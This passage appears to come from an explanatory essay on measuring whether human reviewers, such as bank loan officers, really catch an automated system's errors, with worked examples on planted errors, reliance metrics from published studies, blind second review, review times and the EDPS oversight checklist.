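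Combining the results of planting errors with an audit of overrides gives an estimate of how many real mistakes officers missed. Suppose the bank plants 100 wrong outputs and officers override 80 of them. The bank already estimates from its audit of overrides that officers caught 300 real mistakes. If they catch 80% of real mistakes too, there were 375 in total and they missed 75. The estimate from the random audit was 285 missed mistakes, so the planted mistakes were probably easier to spot than the real ones.

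Invented mistakes are often too easy to catch, because people tend to think of obvious ones, such as a salary with an extra zero. Mistakes found in earlier audits would be more realistic, but they still exclude any that the auditors also missed.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests, for example if every planted file has a new account number. It is fairer to tell staff that tests take place without saying when, but this may make them more attentive, so the measured detection rate may apply only while the tests continue. Planting mistakes also makes them more common, and people notice common targets more easily than rare ones. If ten of 10,000 outputs are wrong and the bank plants another 90, mistakes become about ten times as common.

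An officer who overrode everything would catch every planted mistake, so the bank still has to audit real overrides. If it punished officers for missing planted mistakes, they would probably override more correct outputs to be safe.

Planted mistakes must also not affect real applicants. If an officer accepts a false refusal on a real application, the applicant could lose her loan. The bank can avoid this by using invented applications or by stopping the false decision before it takes effect, though reviewing invented applications leaves officers less time for real ones.

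The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". Read literally, this means misleading a reviewer who has already disagreed, which would test whether she stands by her decision. The ICO may instead have meant planting a bad output to see whether the reviewer disagrees, which would test whether she notices errors. Both tests would be useful, but the ICO lists mystery shopping as an option to consider, not as one of its expectations.

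### Asking for a judgement first

If a bank officer sees the system's output before he forms his own view, his acceptance doesn't show whether he agreed with it or simply deferred to it. The bank can find out by asking him to record a decision before it shows him the output.

Suppose two officers each review 1,000 of a system's outputs and override 50. The first disagrees with 50 outputs and overrides all of them. The second disagrees with 250 but accepts 200 of them anyway. Both officers have an override rate of 5%, although only the second habitually defers to the system.

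Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the recorded judgement to define two measures:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the system was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the person was right at first and the system was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

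Both measures would be 100% for a perfect reviewer. They leave out cases in which the person and the system agreed from the start, because nobody can tell from those whether the person relied on the system, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also argues. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a simpler measure, the switch fraction, which counts how often people change their answer to match the advice. Like the override rate, it doesn't show whether they were right to change it.

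Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with AI advice. The researchers chose the reviews so that the advice was right half the time.

| | Advice only | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |

The researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that people could often recognise wrong advice. But people who were wrong at first also kept their answer 70.4% of the time when the advice was right. Without explanations, people seem mostly to have kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced its answer, people accepted more of the correct advice and hardly any more of the wrong advice. This suggests the explanations helped, although the improvement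 was only borderline significant.

Loan officers might behave differently, since the participants were only slightly better than chance at spotting fake reviews on their own. Explanations don't always help. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, notes that research on their validity in different fields is still limited.

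Neither measure shows how well the reviewer could have done with the information available. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, address this by comparing real people with an ideal decision-maker, who sees the file, the person's first judgement and the system's recommendation and makes the best possible use of them. They define a person's reliance level, *γ*, as the probability of following the system when the two initially disagree:

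*γ* = Pr(final decision = system's recommendation | system's recommendation ≠ first judgement)

Suppose an officer and a system disagree on 100 files, and the system is right on 60 of them.

| | Files on which the decision follows the system | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always following the system | 100 | 60 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 70 | 80 |
| Ideal decision-maker who must follow the system as often as the officer does | 75 | 79 |
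| The officer | 75 | 55 |

The officer makes 25 fewer correct decisions than the ideal decision-maker. He loses only one of these by following the system too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. He loses the other 24 by following it on the wrong files, which they call discrimination loss. A manager who told him to trust the system less would solve almost none of the problem. (To compare studies, the researchers divide each loss by the gap between the ideal decision-maker and the better of always following the system and always following the person, which is 20 here.)

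Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. The participants followed the advice too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Accepting it on the wrong questions reduced their performance much more.

The ideal is hard to estimate. If every file is different, an analyst who knows the right answers can easily credit the ideal decision-maker with knowledge that nobody could have had from the file. The researchers' main results use an upper bound with this weakness, though they confirmed their conclusions with a more cautious estimate. A bank would also need an audit to find out who was right in each disagreement.

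Asking officers for their own judgement before they see the software's recommendation takes up much of the time the software was supposed to save, so a bank might do it for a random 5% of files. The EDPS suggests asking first for tasks that aren't urgent. Officers who have just written "approve" may also be reluctant to change their minds. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether a defendant would be rearrested, and found no clear difference in accuracy between those who made a prediction before seeing an AI's and those who saw the AI's straight away. Guo and colleagues think that conclusion should be reconsidered, because the best achievable results differed between the two groups.

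### Second reviewers, reasons and review times

In a blind second review, another officer decides the same file without knowing the first officer's decision. The EDPS notes that this reduces the influence the first decision would have if the second officer only checked it. But if both officers see the system's output, it may mislead them both.

Two blind reviewers can also be used to estimate how many of the system's mistakes both of them missed. Suppose each finds 60 mistakes in the same files, and 40 are on both lists. The second reviewer found two thirds of the mistakes on the first reviewer's list. If she found the same share of all mistakes, there were 90 in total. Together the reviewers found 80, so they missed 10. This estimate is too low if some mistakes are hard for everyone to see, because those will be missing from both lists.

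Recording reviewers' reasons takes less work than an audit. The ICO expects organisations to log why reviewers override outputs, and its *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems* recommends analysing why they accept them too. Recorded reasons show only what reviewers were willing to write down, but they can help auditors decide where to look. If 40 of 500 overrides cite a wrong salary, auditors can search the accepted files for the same error.

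Review times are even easier to collect, and very short ones are the most informative. An officer who accepts a 20-page file in five seconds hasn't read it, but one who keeps it open for ten minutes may have been doing something else. Averages can hide the very short reviews. If an officer spends five seconds on each of 90 files and ten minutes on each of the other ten, the average is just over a minute. Setting a minimum review time wouldn't ensure that officers read the files, because they could leave each one open until the time was up.

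### The EDPS checklist

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, includes many of these methods. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a formal test of legal compliance. Its examples of performance indicators for oversight are the error detection rate and override frequency. It also recommends that institutions:

- record how often operators disagree with each other
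- periodically test how operators decide without the system's help
- measure operators' average reaction time
- plant anomalies, if this doesn't harm anyone or disrupt the operators' work
- audit a sample of decision logs that includes positive and negative outcomes

Tracking detection as well as overrides is sensible, but the checklist doesn't explain how to calculate a detection rate, which requires an estimate of the errors that operators missed. Planted anomalies and log samples could provide that estimate, but the checklist presents them as measures separate from the indicator. An institution could meet this checklist item even if it defined override frequency as its only indicator.

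The suggested sampling rate of 10% of logs is also a poor rule of thumb, because precision depends mainly on the number of files audited. An office with 300 decisions would audit 30. If 3% of its decisions were wrong, the audit would have about a 40% chance of finding no mistakes. An institution with a million decisions would audit 100,000, far more than it needs for one overall estimate.

The EDPS also warns that a system that "requires frequent human intervention to function correctly" has design deficiencies, and that institutions should not deploy it until they have dealt with the risks. This is reasonable if "requires" is taken literally, because only wrong outputs require correction. In that case the warning is about the error rate, and override frequency can be a poor measure of it.

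| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1% | 20% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 10% |
| False-override rate | 15% | 0% |
| Override rate | 15.8% | 2% |

Staff override System X about eight times as often as System Y, even though Y is wrong 20 times as often. An institution that judged the two systems by override rate would withdraw X and keep Y.

Frequent errors don't always mean a system is badly designed. Suppose a fraud filter flags 100 payments and staff clear 90 of them. If each check takes a minute and the other ten are frauds that would have gone unnoticed, the filter may be doing what the bank wanted. The filter would be much harder to defend if the bank froze all 100 accounts until someone had time to look. The EDPS makes a similar point about police systems, where officers may arrest and search a suspect before anyone corrects the mistake.

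### Whether organisations make these checks

Outside airport screening, there is little public evidence that organisations routinely measure how many errors their reviewers miss. Some of the best evidence has come from outsiders, such as the inspector general who audited Medicare Advantage denials and the researchers who recalculated Allegheny County's risk scores. Michigan's agency resisted re-examining its fraud findings at first, but later did so. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations are inconsistent in making human involvement meaningful, which is a more basic step than auditing it.

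Cost is one likely reason. Another is that an organisation may not want to learn of mistakes it can't easily trace. After the audit in the first example, the bank would know that about 285 of the outputs its officers accepted were wrong, but it could identify only 12 of them. To help the other customers, it would have to work out what the 12 mistakes had in common or re-examine the remaining 9,100 files.
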